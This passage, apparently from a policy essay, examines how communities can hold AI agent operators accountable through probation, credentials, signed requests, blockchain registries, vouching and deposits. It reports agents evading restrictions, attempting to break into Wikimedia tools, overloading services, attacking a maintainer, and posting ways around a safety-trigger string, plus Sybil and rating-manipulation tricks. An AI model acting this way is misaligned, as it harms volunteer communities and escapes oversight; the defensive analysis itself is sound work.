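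In Friedman and Resnick's game, players sometimes defect by accident. The community has to punish accidents too, since otherwise players would cheat on purpose and claim they had slipped. The same reasoning applies to an operator who says the agent acted on its own. Sometimes this will be true, and the penalty will seem unfair, but an operator who expects to be penalized for accidents has a reason to supervise the agent more closely.

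In a volunteer project there may be no income to lose, in which case the lost fees in the worked example are zero however long the wait. Human volunteers usually have something else at stake, such as friendships or job prospects, which the points in Friedman and Resnick's game can represent equally well. But MJ Rathbun's operator was running an anonymous experiment, and the agents on DseWiki were looking for quick answers to somebody else's questions, so neither had much reason to protect a good reputation on the sites they used.

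Support forums had this problem with human members in the 1990s. Friedman and Resnick retell press reports of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in a chat group. When the members found out, she moved to another group with a new story, then did the same again. Someone calling herself Kim, who said she was 15, deceived a group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards the members agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

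The theory treats people like this as a small malicious minority whom dues won't deter. The proof that dues work about as well as any alternative assumes that this minority is tiny, but one operator with many agents could make it large.

A deposit might work better in such a community, because losing it hurts even someone who doesn't plan to stay. It would only have to exceed what the operator gains from the offence, which may be very little for an idle experiment. But somebody would have to hold the money and judge each case, and even a small deposit would turn away some of the students and hobbyists these projects rely on.

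Probation can still limit harm when it deters nobody, because an account can't do much damage by itself while reviewers check all its changes. But this gives the reviewers more work. If a project trusts an account after ten accepted changes, an operator with 50 agents creates at least 500 reviews before the project trusts them all, and can then replace any agent the project bans.

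## Binding an agent to a lasting identity

Probation takes a lot of reviewers' time because one operator's 50 agents can appear to be 50 unrelated newcomers. If a project's maintainers knew that one party ran all 50, they could review them as a single newcomer and ban them together. Identity binding would make this possible by linking an agent's actions to an identifier that nobody can easily discard, ideally one that can be traced to the operator.

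### What an identifier can refer to

When a community bans an agent's identifier, the operator may try to get back in by starting a new instance, switching to another company's model, or buying someone else's account. Whether the ban keeps the operator out depends on what the identifier refers to.

| Identifier refers to | Fresh instance | Different model | Bought account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Fails | Fails | Holds for that instance only |
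| Configuration (instructions, tools, model and settings) | Holds until the operator edits something | Fails | Holds |
| Model | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Account | Holds if the instance uses the same account | Holds if the account is the same | Fails |
| Operator | Holds | Holds | Holds if the site checks who runs the account now |

Banning an agent's configuration or its model has weaknesses. Software would probably identify a configuration by a hash, a short code computed from its files, so changing one word of the instructions would change the hash and evade the ban. A ban on a model also affects everyone else who uses it. Sites can't see an agent's configuration or model, so they would have to trust a statement from the operator or the company hosting the agent.

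Instance identifiers can still serve other purposes. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance, such as a single chat session, an ID and information for anyone who has to deal with it. After an incident, an investigator could find out whom to investigate, and someone facing a malfunctioning system would know whom to ask to shut it down. On DseWiki, such IDs could have shown which copy of the agent made the first backup page, but banning that copy would not have stopped the next one.

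An identity can also combine several of these things. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends one that includes the operator, the agent's online address, its model or software version, the payments it may authorise, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. A community could then ban the operator and tell other sites which version had misbehaved.

### From an operator's identity to an agent's credential

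*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how an operator could lend an agent a limited part of their identity. The scheme builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which let people sign in to one website with an account from another, and relies on digital signatures. Whoever holds a secret key can sign a statement, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it.

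Suppose a student wants her agent to fix bugs in open-source projects. With a record of conduct added, the scheme would work as follows.

1. The student proves her identity to an issuer, such as her university, which gives her a signed token stating who she is.
2. The agent receives its own token, which describes the software and what it can do.
3. The student authorises a third token that refers to the other two and sets limits. The agent may, for example, submit code to three named projects for the next 30 days.
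4. The agent presents its credentials to a project's site, which checks the signatures, the expiry date, the limits and whether anyone has revoked the authorisation.
5. The site records the agent's conduct under an identifier for the student, so the record continues if she replaces the agent or its model.
6. If the agent misbehaves, the site blocks that identifier and sends a report to the student or the issuer. She can revoke the agent's authorisation and grant a narrower one. If she broke the issuer's rules, the issuer can revoke her own credential, which stops her agents on every site that relies on it.

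South and colleagues' tokens cover the first four steps. For the other two, a community needs a place to keep records and someone to read reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a later paper by Chan and colleagues, accordingly treats identity binding and incident reporting as separate things to build.

The block and the revocation contain the agent, but only the report can lead to correction, because it reaches somebody who can rewrite the agent's instructions. With this scheme, Scott Shambaugh could have complained on the first day to MJ Rathbun's operator, or at least to an issuer that knew the operator, without waiting for the operator to come forward. The limits in the third token would probably not have prevented the attack, because the agent published it on its own blog, and a site checks an agent's credentials only if whoever runs the site wants it to.

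Revocation also takes time to reach other sites. A site can immediately block an identifier on its own, but if other sites check for revoked credentials only once a day, the agent can keep working there until the next check. At the peak rate on DseWiki, it could make nearly 2,000 more edits in that time.

### Signed requests on the web

Web engineers in a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, are working on a simpler system that identifies the sender of automated traffic without necessarily naming a person. The group's main draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), is by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other people's websites, and Sandor Major of Google.

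Under the draft, an operator publishes public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address. The receiving site fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then limit or block all requests that include that address, much as it might block an IP address today. The operator can replace the keys without changing the address, so the site can still recognise the agent.

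This could have helped a great deal on DseWiki, where all the agents' traffic apparently passed through one relay that OpenAI controlled. If the relay had signed every request with a single OpenAI address, and the wiki's software had supported such signatures, the moderator could have blocked all the agents with one rule. The block would have worked even when individual agents forgot things or changed names, because the signature would have come from the relay.

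The system is much less effective against an operator who wants to escape a ban. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent may abandon one address and set up another, and they do not try to prevent it. They designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent or whether the agent is benign. In the deterrence formula, *K* rises by little more than the price of a new web address.

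The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page excludes work on tracking or assigning the reputation of particular bots, authenticating the people who use them, and detecting bots that do not take part. Each community would therefore have to judge an agent's conduct itself, and would have no standard way to warn others. A separate IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an agent's operator can publish its identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. This information is self-reported, though a site could compare the expected request rate with the actual one.

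These standards remain unfinished. The IETF approved the group's charter in October 2025, with a target of April 2026 for sending the technical specifications to final review, but the main document was still a working draft on 1 September 2026. The draft's only way to revoke a compromised key was to remove it from the published list, and a site with an earlier saved copy of the list might keep accepting the key for some time.

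American standards work is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk on 10 November, reported that the paper had received over 600 formal responses and still described the resulting demonstration project as planned. NIST staff also published two blog posts on the subject, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. The government has not solved the problem for its own agents. Doug Cossa said it has no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for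 Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The NIST project may not help volunteer communities much, even once it is complete. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes its subject as agents that can access enterprise systems. A company can decide which agents get a login to its systems, but an open wiki accepts contributions from operators it has never dealt with.

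### One account per person

A community can limit how many accounts each person has without learning anyone's name. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose that an issuer check that each applicant is a real person and give each person at most one credential. World ID, a similar commercial system, scans a person's iris to check that they have not registered before.

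When the holder visits a site, their device proves that it has a valid credential without revealing which one. The site receives a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit but differs from the one any other site receives. Even if the issuer and the sites all cooperate, cryptography prevents the issuer from tracing the pseudonym and the sites from matching their records. If the site bans the pseudonym, the person has no other credential from that issuer to return with. This has much the same effect as the once-in-a-lifetime identifiers that Friedman and Resnick illustrated with carbon paper.

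The credential shows that a person is behind an account, but not that the person writes the posts. The holder can let an agent use it, which Adler and colleagues see as a benefit because a person could vouch for an agent acting on their behalf. For a community worried about swarms, the per-person limit may matter more than who writes the posts, because a moderator can cope with one agent per person more easily than with 50.

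The limit has gaps, however. A site that accepts credentials from five issuers may allow five accounts per person. A company can't enrol by iris scan, so it would have to run its agents under its employees' credentials or use a separate scheme for organisations. With a thousand willing employees, it could have a thousand accounts, and a ban would fall on the employee who lent the credential.

### The ERC-8004 registries

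Operators have already registered large numbers of agents under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents. The registries run on Ethereum and other blockchains, which are public records that many computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite past entries. One registry holds the agents' identities and another holds feedback about the agents. Anyone can add to either without permission.

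In *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 530,266 identities registered on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026, seven months after the standard went live on Ethereum. The identities came from 321,100 addresses, the blockchain equivalent of account numbers. The number of identities per address varied widely, as these five blockchains show.

| Blockchain | Addresses that registered agents | Identities per address |
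|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain | 264,877 | 1.2 |
| Monad | 8,581 | 1.2 |
| Ethereum | about 11,300 | 4.5 |
| Celo | 728 | 13.5 |
| Avalanche | 54 | 33.5 |

#### Why an address is not an operator

Shen and colleagues think the low ratios on BNB Chain and Monad are more likely to come from people creating many addresses to collect giveaways than from hundreds of thousands of people each registering an agent. Giveaways often go to each address that has used a service. An address belongs to whoever holds its secret key, and a program can easily generate thousands of keys. A registry entry on the blockchain is lasting proof that somebody with a particular key created an identity at a particular time, but it doesn't show whether that person also holds other keys.

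One address can also represent many operators. Xiong and colleagues, whose data run to 13 May, found an account associated with a platform called Nookplot that had registered 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. Owners can sell an identity because each is a transferable token. The record stays with the token, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation without earning it, and an operator with a bad reputation can sell or abandon the identity.

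Many identities don't seem to belong to a working agent. Xiong and colleagues found a valid registration file with at least one declared service for only 3% of identities on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Chain and 15% on Base.

A limit on registrations per address wouldn't stop people who create many addresses. Shen and colleagues add that neither registration fees nor checks for unique people would stop a single address from registering many agents. They seem right about the checks, unless the registry also limits how many agents each person may have. A per-registration fee should discourage bulk registration somewhat, but there is some evidence from Ethereum that it wouldn't be enough. Registration costs far more there than on the other blockchains, yet Ethereum still had the third-most registrations.

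#### Feedback from a few addresses

The feedback registries had received 505,567 entries by 1 September, nearly one for each identity. Only 21,872 addresses had written them, averaging about 23 each. On BNB Chain, 108 addresses wrote 29,626 entries, and on the Gnosis blockchain, a single address wrote all the feedback.

The software prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by creating another address. The software also doesn't require reviewers to show that they used the agent. Xiong and colleagues found that between 98.7% and 100% of entries on the three blockchains they studied had no declared proof of a payment or a task. When they removed feedback from reviewers they had flagged as Sybils, 86.8% of rated agents on Base had no feedback left.

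An enemy can also destroy an honest agent's score. The most frequently rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, but the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. To bring the average to zero, somebody would need to submit just one rating of

0 − 1,552 × 99.9 ≈ −155,000.

A fixed scale from 0 to 100 would prevent this trick. But if anyone can damage an agent's score for a few cents, a bad score is poor evidence of misconduct and gives the operator little reason to change the agent.

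The standard's designers expected readers to choose which reviewers to trust, and warned that a simple average was open to Sybil attacks. Systems for choosing reviewers have been slow to appear. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping addresses that received their first funds from the same source and limiting each group's influence. This would catch careless operators, though a careful one could fund each address from a different source. Shen and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit to register an agent, or proof of personhood to review one. *AgentValve* tolerates fake identities but limits the total credit that honest agents extend to a cluster of them, so creating more fakes inside the cluster doesn't raise that total.

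These registries mostly serve commerce. In Xiong and colleagues' data, 67% of the agents with a usable description advertised trading or other financial services. But an open-source project that used the registries to screen contributors would face the same problem, because a clean record may belong to a newly created identity.

### Privacy for human contributors

Many Wikipedia editors and open-source contributors use pseudonyms, sometimes because their government or employer would punish them for what they write. If communities control agents by demanding proof of identity, these people may have to identify themselves or leave.

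A site could ask only agents for credentials. Meunier and Major recommend that a signing key represent a company or a role, such as a news-collecting bot, and never a particular person. That works for a company, but the key of a student's only agent would still point to the student. The site would also have to know which accounts belong to agents, and it most needs to find the agents that hide what they are.

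*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) offers a more private alternative. An operator registers with an issuer, called an anchor. The agent then proves to a site that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor without revealing whose it is. The proof includes a code calculated from the endorsement, the site's name and the current time window. If an agent reuses the endorsement on the same site in the same window, the code is identical and the site can refuse. Otherwise, the site issues a credential that allows a fixed number of requests.

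A site can therefore limit how much each agent does, but it can't ban a particular agent, link its visits or build up a record of its conduct. Rescorla and Barnes chose this trade-off because they want to make it hard for sites to discriminate between bots. Even the worst offender gets a fresh allowance in the next time window, so a site can contain misbehavior but not correct it. The anchor could still refuse to renew an operator's endorsement, but because visits are anonymous, a site would struggle to tell the anchor whose agent had misbehaved. The IETF's agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting allotted 40 minutes each to this proposal and the signature draft.

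Personhood credentials lie between these two positions and seem the best fit for a volunteer community. The community can enforce a ban without knowing a contributor's name, as long as it can tell that a new account belongs to someone it has already banned. A pseudonym that lasts on one site is enough for this. But the ban would not be visible to other sites, so agents that moved between more than 20 websites, as OpenAI's did, would start with a clean record on each. A group of related sites could share pseudonyms, though contributors would lose some privacy.

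### Borrowed and stolen credentials

A banned operator may rent somebody else's credential, so the cost of a new name, *K*, is roughly the rent plus any standing left behind. If credentials rent for $20 and a community catches half of all breaches, a ban can't deter a newcomer's breach worth more than $10, however much the operator values access.

People may hesitate to lend a credential if the borrower's misconduct would stay on their own record, but they have less reason to hesitate if they have a separate pseudonym for each site. Most people have never edited Wikipedia, so they would lose almost nothing from a lifetime ban there, and the ban would not follow them to sites they care about. Separate pseudonyms protect privacy, but they also make credentials cheaper to rent. Issuers can respond by making people renew their credentials in person or by tying each credential to a device its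 owner would not want to part with.

Credential theft is a different problem, because the penalty falls on someone who did nothing wrong. NIST (2026) published final guidelines in September on protecting the tokens that people and software use to log in from theft. Meunier and Major recommend a new, short-lived signature for each request, so an attacker who copies one can use it only briefly. This doesn't help if the attacker steals the signing key.

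Someone whose credential is stolen needs a way to replace it, but an offender can falsely report a theft to get a new one. A lasting identity becomes easy to replace if issuers believe every report, but if they believe none, one theft could exclude the victim from a community for life. A reasonable compromise might be to replace a credential on request the first time and require much stronger evidence after that.

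### The power of issuers

An issuer that many communities rely on can exclude an operator from all of them. Rescorla and Barnes would let many independent anchors publish their conditions and let each site decide which to accept, as web browsers already do with the companies that certify secure websites. They also want each agent to need only a few credentials that work almost everywhere, which is easiest with few anchors, but having fewer anchors gives each one more power.

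The conditions for getting a credential matter as much as the number of issuers. Rescorla and Barnes mention requiring proof that the applicant is a registered corporation, or a payment of $100. A large company could easily meet either requirement, but either might exclude a student who wants to try out one agent. If the requirements are low, an operator can collect several credentials. An issuer that charges for credentials may also hesitate to revoke those of its best customers. The IETF charter commits the group to avoiding bottlenecks and addressing the effects on the openness of the web, but an engineering group has little control over who runs the popular issuers.

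### Agents without credentials and sites without staff

Agents do not have to present a credential. Under the signature draft, a site cannot infer from an unsigned request that the sender is a person or that it is trying to avoid detection. An agent that works through an ordinary account, as MJ Rathbun did, is no easier to recognize than before. Voluntary credentials may therefore mostly identify operators who would have answered a complaint anyway. Identifying them is still useful, because a respectable company's agents can do a lot of damage by accident, and OpenAI's activity on DseWiki stopped within about a day of the company learning of it.

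A community can encourage operators to get credentials for their agents by giving those agents more access. It might let an agent with a credential submit ten changes a day and put everything from unidentified newcomers in a queue for review. Human newcomers without credentials would wait in the same queue. If the queue grows too long, they will feel pressure to get credentials too, which brings back the privacy problem.

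Small communities have little power to demand credentials from agents. Rescorla and Barnes think it impractical for a small site to issue its own, because bots would not bother to authenticate there. Checking credentials issued elsewhere also takes some care, because to verify a signature, a site has to fetch keys from an address that a stranger supplied. An attacker could use this to send the site an enormous file or make it contact private machines on its own network. Meunier and Major recommend limits on such downloads and allow an intermediary to do the checking. A platform like GitHub could also check credentials for every project it hosts, which would spare volunteers the work but give the platform more control over who may contribute.

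A very small community may be better off without any of this. Helmut Leitner became the issuer for his own site, DseWiki, when he began handing out passwords on request. He can ask each applicant a few questions, remember the answers and refuse anyone he doubts. This is manageable because the wiki is so quiet.

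## Community rules that hold the operator responsible

When Helmut Leitner gives someone a password for DseWiki, he knows whom to contact if an agent starts using it. A community with thousands of contributors can't interview them all, but it can make a person responsible for everything done with an account, including by an agent. The penalty then falls on someone who will remember it and can rewrite the agent's instructions.

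Communities can do this in several ways, which differ mainly in how much anyone checks before the agent acts.

| Rule | What it requires | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval (Wikipedia) | A named operator, and approval for each task | Volunteers, after a trial | An administrator blocks the bot, and the operator may face sanctions too |
| Account terms (GitHub) | A human who sets up the account and answers for it | The platform | The platform suspends or closes the account |
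| Explained contributions (matplotlib) | A human who understands the change | The maintainer who reviews it | The maintainer rejects the change |
| Vouching | A trusted member's word | Software that consults a list | The software closes the request, and members may denounce the account |
| Refundable deposit | Money paid in advance | Whoever holds the money | The payer loses it |

### Approval before the first edit

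Wikipedia's bot policy covers all automated editing of the English-language edition. An operator must apply for approval of each task, and should be an editor in good standing with experience in that kind of work. Volunteers who know how to write and run bots make up the Bot Approvals Group, which usually allows a short trial. During the trial, the operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes. An editor quoted in the policy says that running a bot without approval is like driving without a licence, which can get people into trouble even if they drive well.

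Wikipedia requires a bot's user page to prominently identify the operator's own account, and it treats the bot as an alternative account of that person. An operator who neglects a bot therefore risks an account that may have years of work behind it, even though Wikipedia doesn't ask for a real name. In the deterrence formula, both the loss *L* and the burden of starting again *K* now include the standing of an experienced editor.

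Operators must also repair any damage and answer complaints promptly and civilly, and they shouldn't use the bot's account to reply to messages about the bot. This last rule matters more now that bots can write plausible replies, because a reply from the bot's account doesn't show that a human has read the complaint.

Wikipedia's bot policy suits simple bots much better than AI agents. It generally bars unsupervised bots from making edits that require human judgement, even spelling corrections. An agent that picks its own topics and writes articles would have little chance of approval, so its operator has little reason to apply. The approvals group can withdraw permission for a task but has no authority over the operator's conduct, which is handled through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures.

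### Responsibility for code

GitHub's terms of service have long required a human to create each account. They allow machine accounts, which only perform automated tasks, but whoever sets one up must supply a valid email address and take responsibility for what it does. So someone was responsible for MJ Rathbun's account from the start. But a maintainer sees only a username, and GitHub may have only an email address.

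Many projects add rules of their own, such as matplotlib's requirement that a human understand the code. A contributor to NuttX, an operating system for small devices, proposed a similar policy on its mailing list, copied from another project. It told people who use AI to make sure they could explain why a change was the correct approach, and not to post a model's output as comments. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a widely used numerical library, requires contributors to understand the related existing code as well, and to disclose which AI tools they used and what those tools generated. Maintainers reject any pull request without this disclosure. SciPy's *AI Policy* is nearly identical and makes people responsible for any code they submit, whether they or an AI wrote it.

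A maintainer can ask questions to test whether a contributor understands a change, but language models are good at explaining code, so a good answer doesn't show that the contributor understands it. NumPy forbids contributors to generate their explanations with AI, which is hard to enforce for the same reason. Requiring contributors to take responsibility for their code is more useful for settling who is to blame. A contributor who has accepted responsibility can't excuse the code by saying that the agent acted alone, and if nobody will take responsibility for a change, a maintainer can reject it without spending time on a review.

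Other communities ban agents outright. The Carpentries, which teaches coding and data skills, bans them in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* and gives maintainers a standard reply that asks for changes, clarification or human review. The first penalty is again a rebuke, but it is addressed to a person.

The people who cause most of the trouble may never read these rules. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, a discussion among developers of the OpenStreetMap website, Norman (2026) points out that an AI policy is aimed at humans, unlike a file of instructions for agents, and that people who put in little effort are unlikely to read it. Norman had considered being stricter about pull requests that fail the project's automated tests, but found that most AI-written ones pass.

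### Vouching and deposits

Software developer Mitchell Hashimoto has tried keeping strangers out of projects by default with his free software, *Vouch*. Willison (2026) linked to its announcement on 7 February, three days before MJ Rathbun's request to matplotlib. Hashimoto argues that the effort of understanding a project's code used to filter out many poor contributions, and that AI tools have removed this filter.

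Under Vouch, a member with permission to change the code writes "vouch" in a comment, and the software adds the newcomer's username to a text file. When somebody proposes a change, the software can close the proposal automatically if their username isn't on the list. Members can also denounce an account and give a reason, such as "Submitted AI slop".

If a project blocks only denounced accounts, a denounced operator can register another. If the project requires vouching, the new account is useless until a member vouches for it, so *K* becomes the effort of winning somebody's trust again. An operator with 50 agents would have to do this 50 times. Douceur identified a weakness in vouching, which is that fake identities, once accepted, can vouch for more fakes. The project avoids much of this weakness because ordinary contributors on the list can't add others.

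The list still records usernames, not people, so somebody can earn a place on it and then let an agent use the account, although they would risk losing that place. The software automatically lets bots through, so a project needs another way to control agents that run as registered bots. Members face no penalty when someone they vouched for misbehaves unless the project adds one, a choice Hashimoto leaves to each project.

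Projects can also read one another's lists. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which moved between projects, could then lose access to many of them after one denunciation. An unfair denunciation would spread the same way, so a project should probably look at the reason before copying the penalty.

A refundable deposit would require less personal trust. A newcomer might pay $20 with each submission and get it back unless a maintainer finds the submission abusive. If maintainers keep the deposit for 80% of abusive submissions and, by mistake, for 2% of honest ones, an abusive submission costs $16 on average and an honest one 40 cents. An operator whose 50 agents each send ten abusive submissions loses about $8,000. Using more accounts doesn't reduce the loss, because every submission needs its own deposit. Paying by card would also identify the operator to a bank, though not to the project.

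Deposits make work for volunteers and turn some newcomers away. They could also give a project a financial reason to find abuse, so the project would do better to give any forfeited money to a charity.

### TomWikiAssist

In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers dealt with an agent whose operator they could identify. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both report that the agent began editing in the first week of the month. It ran on Anthropic's Claude, wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new articles.

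Volunteers flagged TomWikiAssist's writing as AI-generated on 6 March 2026. In *Being Flagged*, a blog post dated the next day, the agent called the warning reasonable and admitted that it should have disclosed sooner that it was an AI (TomWikiAssist, 2026). An editor then posted a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

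Press reports disagree about when Wikipedia banned AI-written text. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) dates the ban to March 2025, a year before the affair, while Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) dates it to 20 March 2026. The later date fits Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), which reported the change on 23 March and explained that the previous guideline only prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. The block therefore came before the stricter rule and rested on the much older requirement for bot approval.

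A few days after the block, Lebleu wrote to the agent on the one page that a blocked account can normally still edit, and asked what its purpose had been. The agent answered at length and named its operator. An editor posted the string again, this time without effect, and the agent drafted a complaint against that editor for incivility and harassment. An administrator then took away its access to that page as well.

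The editor the agent had accused searched the public record of changes to the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had altered it between the two uses of the string. If so, the operator was paying some attention to the dispute and could change the agent within days. He made the agent harder to stop instead of applying for approval or switching it off.

In *The Interrogation*, a post of 12 March, TomWikiAssist (2026) called the block "Fair" but objected to the questions about who was behind the account. The agent wrote that its operator set a general direction, let it choose the articles and did not review edits before they went live. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it also wrote about the string and offered ways around it.

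The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial modelling company. According to Gizmodo, he told 404 Media for *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an "overreaction" and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the angry posts are poor evidence of how an agent reacts to a ban on its own. Jacobs also told Nieman Lab that he didn't see the big deal, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*.

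The community had reached the operator responsible, but he didn't accept that he deserved the penalty. It also had few other ways to penalize him. Wikipedia's strongest leverage over a bot's operator is the operator's own editing account, and an operator who never applies for approval doesn't have to risk one.

The search for an operator also conflicted with Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing editors' real identities. Approval avoids this problem because it requires only the operator's username. Editors had no username to write to, so they asked the agent about its operator's accounts on GitHub and LinkedIn. An agent could answer such questions with a made-up name, and a stranger would then get the blame.

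TomWikiAssist was easy to block because it was open about being an agent. According to ForkLog, Lebleu told reporters that Wikipedia had been lucky, since other agents have an interest in not revealing what they are. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies (relays that make traffic appear to come from people's homes). The account shut down and an administrator blocked it, but The Wikipedian names no operator.

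A community that wants operators to come forward has to treat them better than the ones who hide. Wikipedia's bot policy already recommends a "soft" block for suspected unapproved bots, which stops the account but lets the person behind it register another. An operator who comes forward could then continue as a human editor or apply for approval to run the bot.

### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites

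OpenAI didn't apply for approval either. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, published the results of an investigation into agents it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes much of the statement.

Almost all of the agents' edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice areas that general readers don't see. English Wikipedia allows a very small number of automated test edits in sandboxes without approval, so some of these might have been acceptable. A few other edits changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation thinks the agents were trying to make the tool fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried to break into Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts for volunteers, and to fetch data through it, but they failed at both. Others took notes on their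 tasks in Etherpad. The foundation found no sign that they coordinated there, and no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

The traffic may have been the largest burden. The agents made millions of requests, crawled millions of pages, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service for searching Wikidata, the foundation's free database. This may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May.

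The foundation itself had to trace the activity to OpenAI. It complained in its statement about the effort this took, and it has security staff that most sites lack. For DseWiki, the four independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective did the tracing. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, they found that 98.5% of the suspected edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, and that visitors from addresses associated with OpenAI had looked at the wiki. Many companies rent machines from Microsoft, so the first finding would have been weak evidence of OpenAI's involvement without the visits and the account names.

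Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more sites in the following days. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Fortune reports that agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July. A teacher who noticed a few odd links would have had little reason to suspect one of the world's largest AI companies, and no practical way to prove its involvement.

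OpenAI first responded to the DseWiki report on 4 September, saying it couldn't respond meaningfully because it hadn't reviewed the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The next day it acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident", which OpenAI officials had known about for weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) quotes the company saying that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand". Misalignment is the industry's word for AI behaving in ways its makers didn't intend.

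OpenAI then promised a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents during training, testing and use. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported on 7 September that OpenAI planned to publish it in the coming weeks. In a later report carried by Euronext, OpenAI said it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had so far found nothing else on the scale of their July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to OpenAI, the review covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day.

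The Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to acknowledge that they are responsible for monitoring their agents and preventing harm. At a minimum, it wants nonprofit sites to be able to identify AI systems easily and choose how those systems use the sites' services. The signed requests described earlier would let sites identify the systems easily and make it much easier to control their use. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the findings. In a Politico interview the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that AI's benefits make some harm worth tolerating.

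### Where penalties on operators fail

An anonymous operator can ignore most of these rules. Matplotlib could not enforce any rule against the person operating MJ Rathbun, because the project knew only the account. Vouching and deposits work better against anonymous operators because the operator has to earn trust or pay before the agent can do anything, so the community doesn't have to find anyone afterwards.

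Hands-off operators are hard to influence, even when a community knows who they are. Checking an agent's work takes time every week, while registering another account after a ban takes a few minutes, so an operator who only wants to save time will let the agent run and accept the occasional ban. Jacobs didn't review his agent's edits in advance, and MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to deal with complaints itself. A community can make an operator's silence a breach in itself, so that an agent loses access if its operator doesn't reply within a few days. Wikipedia's policy comes close to this by making good communication a condition of running any bot.

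Publicity can reward an operator who wants attention. MJ Rathbun's operator called the agent a social experiment, and a furious reaction from volunteers is an interesting result for such an experiment. If the operator values attention more than the account, a public denunciation makes another breach more likely. Wikipedia volunteers have long tried to deny vandals recognition by undoing their edits with as little comment as possible, and the same approach seems sensible for agents whose operators want attention. Other communities still need to know about the agent, and a plain entry on a shared list would warn them without giving the operator much publicity.

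It is hard to tell whether any of these rules reduces misconduct. Hashimoto calls Vouch experimental, and its documentation gives no figures for Ghostty, the terminal program that uses it. The requirement for bot approval didn't stop TomWikiAssist or OpenAI's agents, but any operators who kept their agents away because of the policy would have left no incident to count. A project could compare how many abusive requests it received in the months before and after adopting a rule, but the number of agents is probably growing, so abuse might rise even if the rule works.

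A volunteer community can do little to hurt a company the size of OpenAI. A block has almost no effect on the company, since its agents used these sites only because they were convenient and could move to others. AI companies value Wikipedia's articles as training data, but Wikipedia can't threaten to withhold them, because anyone may copy them and the foundation provides complete copies for download. The pressure on OpenAI came from journalists, lawmakers and the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the German wiki.

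Yet a company like this may be the easiest operator to correct once somebody reaches it, because it has staff who can investigate and a public image to protect. The agents left DseWiki quickly once OpenAI knew about them, so one email to the right person in early June might have been more effective than six weeks of deleting pages.

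## Legal liability, registration and penalties on the agent itself

Unlike a wiki, a court can order a company to pay damages or to stop doing something. When an AI agent harms someone, the law could penalise its operator, the developer of its model, or the agent itself. Courts already hear claims against operators and developers, but penalising an agent would require new law because an AI agent can't currently own money or be a defendant.

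### The operator

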